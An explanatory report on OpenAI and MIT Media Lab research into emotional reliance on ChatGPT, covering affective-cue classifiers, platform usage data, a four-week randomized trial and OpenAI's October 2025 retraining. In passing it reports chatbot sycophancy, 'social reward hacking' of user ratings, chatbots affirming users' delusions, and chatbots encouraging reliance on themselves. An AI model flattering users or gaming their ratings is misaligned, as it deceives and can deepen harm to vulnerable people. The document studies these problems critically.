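# OpenAI's research on emotional reliance and sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

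## Why OpenAI studied emotional use of ChatGPT

Most people ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, practical questions, but some also talk to it when they are lonely or frightened, and a few grow attached to it. OpenAI's researchers use the term "affective use" for emotional engagement with the chatbot, such as seeking comfort or expressing affection. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of who uses ChatGPT this way and how they fare. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had retrained ChatGPT to respond better to people who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal crisis or heavy emotional dependence on the chatbot.

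In March 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported on a four-week randomized trial with 981 participants. Those who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialized less, and scored higher on questionnaires about emotional dependence and compulsive use. The companion study of ordinary ChatGPT users, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), also linked very high use to self-reported signs of dependence. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that undesired responses had fallen by 65 to 80%, depending on the subject.

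The March and October figures measure different things. The March figure is a correlation based on people's own accounts, and participants decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT beyond five minutes a day. The October figure describes text produced by a model, which OpenAI judged against its own written standards. OpenAI did not report whether anyone was less lonely or less dependent after the update, so both findings could be right even if the update did little about the problem found in March.

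### Basic concepts

OpenAI changes the language models behind ChatGPT, including the default model, which answers when a user has not picked another. It also replaces the default without changing its name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of the default model GPT-5 Instant, from 15 August and 3 October 2025. "GPT-5" alone is therefore too vague a label for most of what follows, and the version's date is also needed. A change to the default also affects many people who did not ask for it. Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience in early 2025 at more than 400 million people a week.

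A company builds a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which makes it fluent but doesn't train it to behave in any particular way. In post-training, trainers show the model examples of good responses or reward the responses that raters prefer, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar responses more likely. In 2024, for example, OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o to refuse when a user asks it to identify a private person by voice. On OpenAI's own test, an early version refused correctly 83% of the time and the released version 98%. Some failures typically remain because post-training changes how often a model does something without guaranteeing what it will do in the next conversation. The October update worked the same way, which is why OpenAI reported its effect as a fall in a rate.

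Those voice figures come from a system card, a document a company publishes with a new model to describe the risks it tested for, the results, and the safeguards it added. The company writes the card itself, though outsiders may do some of the testing. For GPT-4o, OpenAI brought in more than 100 red teamers, people who try to provoke a model into bad behaviour before its release. The October 2025 addendum supplements the card for GPT-5.

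A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality in which a person may have delusions, see or hear things that are not there, or think or speak in a disorganized way. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, usually with little sleep, racing thoughts and reckless decisions. Severe mania can include psychosis. OpenAI treats psychosis and mania as emergencies and an isolated delusion as a milder signal. It refers only to "possible signs" of these states because nobody can diagnose a person from chat messages alone.

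A chatbot's answers can reinforce a user's delusions. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user believes that aircraft overhead are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. A friend would probably object, or at least look worried, but a model trained to please may go along with the idea, ask for more detail and help build the story. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* similarly describes how delusions can develop when a chatbot affirms grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas.

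### From a first warning to the October 2025 report

OpenAI raised the issue of emotional reliance before there was much public pressure to do so. Its *GPT‑4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, has a short section on "anthropomorphization and emotional reliance". GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, with an average delay of about a third of a second, and OpenAI thought a lifelike voice might strengthen people's tendency to anthropomorphize the model, or attribute human qualities to it. OpenAI reported that some users in early tests had spoken to the model as if they shared a bond with it, and gave the example "This is our last day together."

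OpenAI said these instances appeared benign, but it raised a concern that recurs throughout the later work, that people who form social relationships with a model may feel less need for other people. This might help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. OpenAI added that a model's ability to remember personal details makes the product compelling but could also create dependence. It had not measured these effects in 2024 and said it intended to study emotional reliance further.

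The March 2025 studies carried out that further work. Phang and colleagues built their classifiers, which automatically detected emotional content in conversations, partly from material that the GPT-4o red teamers had produced. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, because they expected speech to prompt more emotional use than text. They began assembling their groups of users in the last quarter of 2024 and surveyed them in mid-November.

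OpenAI and the Media Lab announced both studies on 21 March 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) that it wanted "to stay ahead of emerging challenges", both for itself and for the industry. The dates support this, at least for the research, because OpenAI had planned the studies and collected the platform data before the events that made the subject notorious.

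Those events began in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with nearly anything they proposed, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and blamed training that had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings. Phang and colleagues had pointed to this mechanism a month earlier, citing early evidence of "social reward hacking", in which a model exploits social cues such as flattery to win better ratings.

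Through the spring and summer, newspapers carried accounts of people whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed delusions. CBS News later reported on one of them, Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer from Los Angeles who went to a beach one evening in April 2025 for a date with a fellow writer named Aven, but nobody came. Accounts like hers show that such cases happen, but not how common they are or how many of the people would have become ill without a chatbot.

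On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide in April. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, a claim no court had yet tested. The March research could not have picked up such a case. Both studies excluded users who gave their age as under 18, and neither measured suicidal thinking or psychosis. The trial's four outcomes were loneliness, socialization, emotional dependence and problematic use.

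On 2 September, a week after the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a plan for the next 120 days. OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. It also announced that when its systems detect signs of acute distress, they pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI expected reasoning models to follow safety guidelines more consistently. The plan also introduced a council of experts on well-being and a larger network of physicians to advise the company.

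It is hard to tell from outside how much the lawsuit drove this work. OpenAI wrote that the work was "already underway", and some evidence supports this, since it had started to convene the council earlier in the year and had worked with the physicians for about a year on tests of medical knowledge and advice. But OpenAI published its timetable, which promised to launch as much as possible before the end of the year, only after the Raines had sued. Most likely, OpenAI already had a research programme and the events of the summer led it to set a deadline.

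OpenAI launched the retrained default model on 3 October and published its report on 27 October. In the report, it also committed to adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing later models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It wrote that its guide to this category built on its earlier work in the area.

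The trial's participants talked to GPT-4o, and the platform data came from late 2024, but by October 2025 the default model was GPT-5. Nobody has repeated the March trial on the model that OpenAI retrained, so the link between heavy use and poor scores may be stronger or weaker with that model.

### Who did the work and who held the data

Jason Phang, Michael Lampe, Lama Ahmad and Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI led the paper on the platform study. Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu, Valdemar Danry, Eunhae Lee, Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab led the paper on the trial. All eleven are credited on both papers. The papers used different methods, but because the same group wrote both, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

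OpenAI was solely responsible for the platform study. Its researchers built the classifiers and ran them on the conversations, and they consulted the MIT team on the survey questions. To protect privacy, they kept only the labels and did not let anyone read the conversations. This was sensible, but it means that outsiders cannot check the labels against the conversations behind the published results. OpenAI did publish the classifier prompts, which outsiders can try on their own conversations.

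The trial was more of a joint effort than OpenAI and MIT suggested in their announcement, where they credited the MIT team with conducting it. In the paper's statement of contributions, Phang and colleagues wrote that both sides "collaborated closely on designing and running" the trial and on the analysis. The two institutions obtained ethics approval together and registered their research questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. MIT led the paper that most directly tests whether ChatGPT affects people, but it relied on OpenAI for the platform and the data. Participants used specially configured ChatGPT accounts, and their conversations went first to OpenAI's researchers, who removed personal details before passing the data to MIT.

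OpenAI and MIT Media Lab each published the joint announcement on their own site. OpenAI's copy ends with a section on the company's goals, including a promise to update its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. MIT Media Lab's copy, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, is otherwise the same but omits that section, so only OpenAI committed to act on the subject.

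MIT has no stated role in the October work. OpenAI's staff defined the problems, trained the model, counted the undesired responses and wrote the report, which was published without individual names. The outside contribution came from the Global Physician Network, a pool of clinicians that OpenAI had assembled. In September OpenAI counted more than 250 physicians in the network, over 90 of whom had contributed to research on mental health. By late October the network had nearly 300 members and explicitly included psychologists. More than 170 of them had helped in the preceding months, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the responses of different models. The clinicians brought expertise that OpenAI needed, but OpenAI chose them, set their tasks and decided which of their findings to publish.

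Andrea Vallone, the best-documented leader of OpenAI's mental-health work, founded the company's "Model Policy" research team and spent 2025 leading its research on how models should respond to emotional dependency and distress. Phang and colleagues also thanked her for comments on the March paper. In November 2025, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* relayed a WIRED report that she would leave at the end of the year. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported in January 2026 that she had moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

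More senior staff have also changed. Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*, reported that mental health concerns were the first task for Simo, who joined in 2025 to run OpenAI's applications. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had resigned. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed his exit among "a spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams, along with the exit of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year.

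## Detecting emotional cues in real conversations

OpenAI's researchers wanted to find out how often people use ChatGPT emotionally, but had decided not to read the conversations themselves, so they used a language model to pick out the emotional ones from millions. Phang and colleagues wrote a set of 25 short prompts called EmoClassifiersV1, each with one question about whether a conversation contains a particular affective cue. An affective cue is a sign of emotion or attachment in a message from either the user or ChatGPT, such as a pet name or a request for comfort.

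### How the classifiers work

Five top-level classifiers screen conversations. For each, the language model checks the whole conversation for signs of one broad theme: loneliness, vulnerability (openness about struggles or sensitive feelings), problematic use, self-esteem, or possible dependence on the chatbot for validation and support.

Twenty sub-classifiers then look for narrower cues. Phang and colleagues tied each one to at least one of the five themes. If a conversation contains none of a sub-classifier's themes, the software skips that sub-classifier and records a "no". This saves a lot of computing, since many conversations on the platform have little emotional content. It also means the sub-classifiers miss any cues in a conversation that the screen wrongly passed over.

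Twelve of the sub-classifiers apply to the user's messages. They detect cues such as affectionate language, seeking support, sharing problems, wishing that the chatbot had feelings, preferring it to people for emotional talk, and fear of addiction. Six apply to the chatbot's messages and detect pet names, personal questions, expressions of affection or desire, demands on the user, and claims to be sentient. Two apply to a user's message together with the reply, one detecting relationship titles such as "girlfriend" or "husband" and the other detecting deeply personal questions.

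The pet-name prompt is a simple example. It begins with an instruction for the language model to analyse the emotional content of chatbot conversations. This is followed by the question "Does the assistant's message involve the use of a pet name", with "honey", "sweetie" and "baby" as examples, and then a snippet of conversation with its last message marked. The model has to judge only the marked message, using the earlier ones as context, and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". In the paper's sample snippet, a user calls ChatGPT their best friend and the chatbot replies "Neat!" The correct answer is "no", because the reply contains no pet name. The user's remark would count under affectionate language, which has its own prompt. Phang and colleagues do not explain in the paper how they counted "unsure" answers.

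All the prompts share some general instructions. If the user wants help with a story, the model should ignore what happens in it, so that a novelist drafting a love scene isn't mistaken for someone in love with ChatGPT. The model should also ignore descriptions of images that the user wants ChatGPT to generate. It may answer "no" when a message is too short to judge.

Some of the definitions are loose. "Affectionate language" includes appreciation, such as "Thank you for being here". The sub-classifier for distress at the chatbot's unavailability also covers frustration when it fails "to serve the user's purpose", which could include annoyance at a wrong answer. The chatbot counts as expressing a desire if it writes "I want to help you with your problem", but not if it writes "I hope you have a great day!" High rates on these classifiers may partly reflect politeness and stock phrases. Pet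 names and relationship titles are less ambiguous and much rarer.

### How one message can mark a whole conversation

The basic version of EmoClassifiersV1 checks each relevant message separately and counts the whole conversation as positive if it flags any of them. This rule exaggerates the amount of emotion in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages that contain no cue, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in n such messages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for 5 messages, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so the rule alone could make them look more emotional than they are.

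Phang and colleagues saw the problem and worked out a correction. Let N be the number of messages checked, m the number that got a "yes", and K the number of messages in a standard conversation. Instead of 1, a long conversation gets the score

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages out of N. The score is the probability that K messages drawn at random from the conversation would include at least one "yes". If K is 10, a 50-message conversation with a single "yes" scores 0.2, and one with five scores about 0.69. Conversations shorter than K keep their ordinary score of 0 or 1. When Phang and colleagues applied the correction to conversations from the randomized trial, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed much the same. Long conversations therefore explain only part of the link between heavy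 use and affective cues. The paper's other results use the uncorrected score.

For the platform study, Phang and colleagues gave the language model the whole conversation and asked each classifier's question once, instead of checking message by message. This keeps errors from accumulating across messages, but it seems to have changed what some classifiers detect. In the trial, where the software checked single messages, the chart of how often the chatbot expressed a desire needs a scale that goes up to 30% of conversations. On the platform, the rates were between 0.1% and 0.6% among the power users who had answered the survey. The trial had different participants, some with assigned topics, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. More likely, the language model misses passing phrases when it judges a long transcript all at once. It is safer to compare groups within one study than to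 compare rates across the two.

The unit of counting also affects the results in other researchers' work. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adults who used Replika and Character.AI, two services popular for AI companionship. They looked for behaviours that suggest emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. At least one such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. In the two March papers, Fang and colleagues ran the same classifiers as Phang and colleagues on the trial's conversations, but counted by message rather than by conversation.

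### How far to trust the labels

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against "a small set of internal conversation examples". They did not publish the size of these sets or the error rates. They acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes and that performance depends on which language model runs the prompts. They think the results describe broad patterns and should not be used as precise judgments about single conversations.

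That is a fair position for comparing groups, but it leaves the absolute rates hard to interpret. Interpreting them requires the classifiers' precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases they find). If a classifier flags 3% of conversations with a precision of one third, the real cases it has found make up only 1% of all conversations.

Classifiers for this kind of task can have low precision. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They adapted another OpenAI classifier, which sorts messages into asking for information, requesting a task, and expressing feelings or reflections. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand without seeing the model's answers. The model found 78% of the conversations the researcher labelled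 expressive, but only 35% of the model's expressive labels matched the researcher's. In many of the false positives, people had shared something personal while asking for information or help. By the model's labels, expressive conversations had grown to about a fifth of the total. If these two rates hold across the whole collection, the true share is nearer 9%.

This was a different classifier, so the result doesn't show that EmoClassifiersV1 is equally error-prone, but it does show why OpenAI should have published its own error rates. Nguyen and colleagues had five people label the companion conversations, then tested freely available language models against those labels. At least one set-up performed satisfactorily on 12 of the 14 behaviours. OpenAI could have done something similar with the trial's conversations, because the participants had consented to having their individual data analysed.

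After seeing early results from the first set, Phang and colleagues built a second, EmoClassifiersV2, with 53 classifiers. Each has a question, written criteria and its own internal validation set, and some have alternative wordings of the question to help researchers get a more precise answer. Several of the new classifiers concern potentially harmful behaviour by the chatbot, such as discouraging the user from seeking support in the real world, encouraging reliance on itself, or agreeing with everything. V2's size and lack of a screening stage made it too costly to run on millions of conversations, so Phang and colleagues ran it only on the trial data. The platform study therefore has no figures for how often ChatGPT did any of these things in ordinary use.

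OpenAI's released prompts cover both sets. *Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"* (2025), an entry in the code index Ecosyste.ms, dates the repository to 17 March 2025, four days before the announcement, and lists a licence that allows almost any reuse. Outsiders could therefore use the prompts to measure the error rates themselves.

### Whose conversations OpenAI analysed

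The platform study includes roughly 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. OpenAI's announcement refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which seems to count the classifications. The first version of the paper gives the number of conversations as over 4 million in its abstract and over 3 million in its body.

The two main figures work out to about 12 classifications per conversation, five of which are the screen. If each classifier counts once, the average conversation then went through about seven of the twenty sub-classifiers, so the screen can't have been very strict.

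Phang and colleagues compared power users with control users. Power users ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, by number of messages, on at least one day. Once they qualified, they stayed in the group for the rest of the study. Control users were a random sample of all Advanced Voice Mode users. For both groups, the classifiers ran only on transcripts of conversations in that mode, so the language model received the words but not the tone of voice.

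This design assumes that the heaviest voice users are also the most likely to use ChatGPT emotionally, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. They had a good reason for choosing it, since a random sample of all ChatGPT users might have contained very few emotional users. But the design would have missed someone who typed to ChatGPT for hours every night about a divorce and never spoke to it. Neither group represents ChatGPT's users as a whole.

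The software attached the labels to each user's internal identifier, so the researchers could follow a power user over time and match the labels to that person's survey answers.

The pop-up survey had 11 multiple-choice questions and drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. Among respondents, about 42% of power users and 32% of control users agreed or strongly agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend. About 41% of power users and 37% of control users found talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face. In both groups, more than half said they could tell it things they weren't comfortable sharing with others, and over 60% expected to be upset if they lost access for a time.

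Phang and colleagues correctly call the friendship and face-to-face views a minority, but a third of randomly chosen voice users would be a remarkably large share. The figure is probably too high, because people could ignore the pop-up and those with warm feelings towards ChatGPT may have been readier to answer it. The pop-up also appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices, so respondents had to be people who used both.

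### Why emotional use can be both rare and intense

Power users triggered every classifier more often than control users did. For some cues, including pet names and demands by the chatbot, they did so more than twice as often.

To see how the cues were distributed across users, Phang and colleagues looked at the roughly 6,000 power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. They calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered each classifier, then ranked users by that share. For most classifiers, most users' shares were at or near zero, typically below 1%. The shares became substantial only in the top tenth of users, where a small number triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

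OpenAI reported that emotional engagement is "rare in real-world usage" and that a small group of heavy users accounts for much of it. Both can be true because the first statement is about the share of conversations and the second is about which users have them. In a hypothetical group of 100 users with 100 conversations each, ChatGPT might use a pet name in 60 conversations with each of five users and never with the other 95. Pet names would then appear in 3% of all conversations (300 of 10,000), but in 60% of those five users' conversations.

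The average is therefore a poor guide to risk. If emotional use does harm anyone, it probably harms the few people whose conversations are most emotional, and a survey or experiment on typical users could miss them. Even a small share of ChatGPT's users would be many people, since one in a thousand of the 400 million weekly users at the time would be 400,000. The real share cannot be estimated from the platform study because it did not sample ChatGPT's users at random. OpenAI first published percentages for its whole user base in October 2025, using different definitions.

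The word "rare" also fits some cues better than others. Among power users who answered the survey, the chatbot asked a personal question or showed strong interest in the user in roughly 27 to 45% of conversations, depending on how friendly the user felt towards it. The loneliness screen flagged more than half of them. OpenAI's claim that the "vast majority" of conversations contained no affective cues can be true only if it leaves out this broad screen and the most common cues.

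Phang and colleagues sorted users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking support. The charts show that each kind of cue is concentrated in a few users, but not how many users show all of them at once. That number would be closer to what most readers imagine when they hear of a small, highly attached group.

### People who call ChatGPT a friend

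Phang and colleagues compared survey answers about ChatGPT with actual conversations for about 400 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. The table shows the share of conversations that triggered each classifier, for users who strongly disagreed and users who strongly agreed that ChatGPT was a friend.

| Classifier | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
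| Loneliness (screen) | 56.9% | 72.9% |
| Possible dependence (screen) | 4.7% | 11.2% |
| User seeks company or relief from loneliness | 18.4% | 34.0% |
| User seeks support | 10.8% | 21.4% |
| User prefers the chatbot to people | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Chatbot expresses affection | 4.3% | 15.9% |
| Chatbot uses a pet name | 0.8% | 11.2% |

Every rate is higher among users who strongly agreed, and the rate for pet names is 14 times as high. This is the best evidence in the paper that the classifiers detect something real, since the survey answers came from the users themselves. The evidence is weaker for some rows because the classifier prompt overlaps with the survey question. The prompt on relief from loneliness, for example, lists "referring to the chatbot as a friend" as an indicator, so users who think of ChatGPT as a friend and say so will trigger it more or less by definition. Pet names are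 better evidence because they come from the chatbot and don't overlap with the survey question in this way.

The loneliness screen flagged 57% of conversations even among people who firmly rejected the idea of friendship with ChatGPT. It may work as a coarse filter, but it is a very poor measure of how many conversations involve loneliness.

Even among users who strongly agreed that they regard ChatGPT as a friend, nearly nine in ten conversations contained no pet name and almost four in five contained no request for support. They still seem to use it mostly for other things.

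The comparison doesn't show whether ChatGPT's pet names encouraged people to feel close to it or whether people who already felt close invited them. One way users could have invited them is through custom instructions, a setting where users describe how they want ChatGPT to respond. Phang and colleagues found that, among power users generally, rates were much the same with and without custom instructions. That makes it less likely that users had written the affection into their settings, though they could still have asked for it in conversation.

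People who said that ChatGPT had increased their desire to interact with others sought support in 20.7% of their conversations, compared with 8.5% for those who said it had decreased that desire, which is the opposite of what might be expected. The difference could easily be chance, since there were only 400 people, most of them probably in the "no change" group. Still, it is a reason not to treat every request for comfort as a sign of withdrawal from other people. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in 63.2% of the companion conversations but signs of harm in only 10.5%.

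### Changes over time

Phang and colleagues also followed power users for up to three months after they joined the list. For each user, they calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered a given classifier, then fitted a straight line through those values and used its slope to measure the trend. If the share of someone's conversations containing pet names rose steadily from zero to 40% over 40 days, the slope would be one percentage point per day. The analysis includes only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half of the group.

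Most slopes were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. This is mildly reassuring, as there is no sign that heavy use generally leads to more emotional use within a few months. However, people joined the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, which weakens this evidence. If something like a breakup had caused both the heavy use and the emotional talk, both would tend to subside afterwards. Anyone whose attachment had grown before that day would also have a flat slope, but at a high level. Phang and colleagues note that enrolling people after they had become heavy users may have biased the results.

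The rising group is just as hard to interpret. Random day-to-day variation would give some users upward slopes and others downward ones even if nobody's habits had changed, and the paper does not compare its results with what chance would produce. Where the change was real, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or an event in the person's life caused it.

Three months may also be too short. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared people's first three active months on ChatGPT with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations labelled expressive rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of the users. Their classifier overcounts such conversations, but this could explain the whole rise only if it overcounted much more in the later months. These were ordinary users in other countries, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, but it suggests that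 people change how they talk to ChatGPT over years, which a three-month study would miss.

### Voice and text

Before the main study, Phang and colleagues removed personal details from a separate set of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024 and ran the classifiers on them. The set included typed conversations and spoken ones from both of ChatGPT's voice modes. Most classifiers flagged spoken conversations 3 to 10 times as often as typed ones.

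The gap seems to support OpenAI's concern, which dates from 2024, that a lifelike voice would strengthen attachment. But the older Standard Voice Mode triggered the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode. Standard mode converts the user's speech to text, uses an ordinary text model to write the answer, and then reads it aloud. If lifelike speech were the main cause, the advanced mode should have triggered the classifiers more often. Phang and colleagues suggest that users were not yet familiar with the advanced mode.

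A simpler explanation for the gap is that people choose how to talk to ChatGPT, and those who want company are more likely to use voice than those who want a spreadsheet formula. The trial supports this explanation, because when voice was assigned at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users' conversations contained more affective cues.

Because of this gap, the platform study's main figures, which come only from spoken conversations, probably overstate how common affective cues are across all ChatGPT use, most of all for power users. The study also misses attached users who type. OpenAI therefore had good grounds for calling emotional use uncommon overall, but much weaker evidence about who the heavily attached users are and how many there are.

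### Who and what the study leaves out

Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English, and they excluded power users who had 80% or less of their conversations in English. Filtering by language can disproportionately remove emotional conversations. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian data, 88.6% of conversations in which people requested a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of expressive conversations. Most of that difference came from the topics people discussed, but an English-only study excludes the non-English conversations regardless of the reason. Someone who works in English and confides in Hindi would either be dropped from OpenAI's sample or be included without the Hindi conversations.

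The platform study's most important omission is a measure of users' health. Several classifiers have names that resemble the trial's outcomes, such as loneliness and problematic use, but they label transcripts and don't measure how a person is doing. For example, someone can feel better for talking about being lonely, or sound cheerful while giving up their friends. Survey respondents gave their opinions of ChatGPT only once and did not complete a standard questionnaire on loneliness or mental health. Researchers can therefore use the study to identify heavy emotional use, but not to tell whether the people involved were doing well or badly.

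## The four-week randomized trial

The trial measured how people were doing after weeks of using ChatGPT, which the platform study could not do. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a way of talking to ChatGPT and a type of topic to discuss, then compared questionnaire scores across the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, including in loneliness. If one group later scores worse than another by more than chance would explain, the most likely cause is what the researchers varied.

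### Who took part and what they did

Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 (39%) completed the study. They paid participants $100 and asked them to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

Losing three in five recruits is a serious weakness. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but the people who stayed may differ from group to group. If lonely people assigned to discuss personal subjects every day found it painful and quit, their group would look less lonely at the end than if they had stayed. Anyone who quit because the chatbot upset them would also have no final score.

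The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. This made nine groups, with an average of 109 people who finished in each. To compare the three modes, the researchers could pool the conversation types and have about 327 people per mode. They could likewise pool the modes to compare conversation types.

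The personal groups got daily prompts like those someone might bring to a companion chatbot, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal groups got prompts closer to ordinary use of an assistant, such as discussing how historical events shaped modern technology. The open-ended groups chose their own subjects.

Before the trial, Fang and colleagues registered two main questions: whether an engaging voice would lead to different outcomes from text or a neutral voice, and whether personal conversations would lead to different outcomes from the other two types. The researchers assigned the conditions in both questions, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, which is the subject of the best-known finding, that heavier users did worse.

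### How one model got two personalities

The researchers created both voice personalities in Advanced Voice Mode by changing the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. One prompt made the chatbot more emotionally expressive, and the other made it more reserved. Each personality could speak in either of two stock ChatGPT voices, one male-sounding and one female-sounding.

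The comparison between the two personalities isolates the effect of warmth better than the comparison between text and voice, because both personality groups spoke to the same model through the same feature. Text and voice differ in many other ways, any of which could explain a difference between those groups. People type more slowly than they talk, and when typing they can reread what they wrote and confide in a chatbot in public without being overheard.

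The trial compared people told to use voice with people told to use text, but those in the voice groups could still type to ChatGPT, and some did both. This kind of mixing tends to shrink any real difference between the groups.

### What the questionnaires measured

The trial had four outcomes, each with its own standard questionnaire. A participant's score is the average of their answers.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | First measured |
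|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1 to 4 | Start of the study |
| Socialization | LSNS-6, a short form of the Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | After week one |
| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | After week one |

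A higher score is worse on every scale except socialization. The loneliness scale measures how often people feel, for instance, that they lack companionship. The socialization scale measures how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, could talk to about private matters, or could call on for help. It doesn't measure hours spent with other people, so a person could cancel every dinner for two weeks and still give the same answers. Four weeks is therefore a short time to expect much change in this score.

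Emotional dependence here means needing the chatbot and feeling distress at separation from it. The researchers measured it with a scale they adapted from a questionnaire about dependence on another person. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

Participants first answered the questions about dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot. This is understandable, since people can't report missing a chatbot they haven't used. But it means the starting scores already include any effects of the first week. If the engaging voice raised scores within days and the effect then levelled off, an analysis that adjusts for the starting score would hide most of it.

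### How much people used ChatGPT

Participants used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day on average, and the highest individual average was 27.65 minutes. Over 28 days, that comes to about two and a half hours for the average participant and about 13 hours for the heaviest user.

Participants averaged barely more than the five minutes a day that the researchers asked for. If everyone had met that minimum, the extra minutes would have allowed only about 14 people to match the heaviest user, with everyone else at exactly five minutes. So either very few people far exceeded the requirement or many fell short of it. Either way, most participants seem to have done roughly what the study paid them to do, and "heavy use" in the trial means roughly 15 minutes a day. The people in news reports who talked to ChatGPT for hours each night are far outside this range.

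In the companion paper, Phang and colleagues counted 31,857 conversations in the trial, a little more than one per person per day, with about ten messages in each.

### What the March 2025 analysis found

Phang and colleagues reported that, across all nine groups, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less after four weeks. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because every group used it. When the research came out, Fang noted the lack of a comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT and said the researchers had not controlled how long people used it, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. A later 28-day study of 12,365 people did include a group that carried on as normal (Fortune, 2026).

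To compare the groups, Fang and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. They predicted a person's final score from the starting score, the assigned mode and conversation type, and the average minutes of use per day. The coefficient for each mode is the difference in final score between people in that mode and people using text who had the same starting score and daily use.

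Voice users were slightly less emotionally dependent than text users who spent as long with ChatGPT, with coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging voice. According to the abstract of the March paper, voice chatbots "initially appeared beneficial" for both loneliness and dependence.

These differences are tiny. The dependence score is the average of nine answers, each from 1 to 5, so a difference of 0.11 is equivalent to voice users answering one question one step lower than text users and the other eight the same. The neutral voice's difference of 0.07 is equivalent to about six in ten people answering one question one step lower and the rest not changing any answers. The two differences are just under 3% and 2% of the score's full range.

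Fang and colleagues also reported that the advantage of voice over text shrank as daily use rose, especially with the neutral voice. They tested for this with an interaction term, which lets the effect of extra minutes differ between modes. To use an invented rate, if dependence rose by 0.01 more per extra daily minute with neutral voice than with text, an advantage of 0.07 would be gone after seven more minutes. Beyond that point, neutral-voice users would show more dependence than text users. Few people used ChatGPT for much more than five minutes a day, so the estimates for heavy use are based on a small number of participants.

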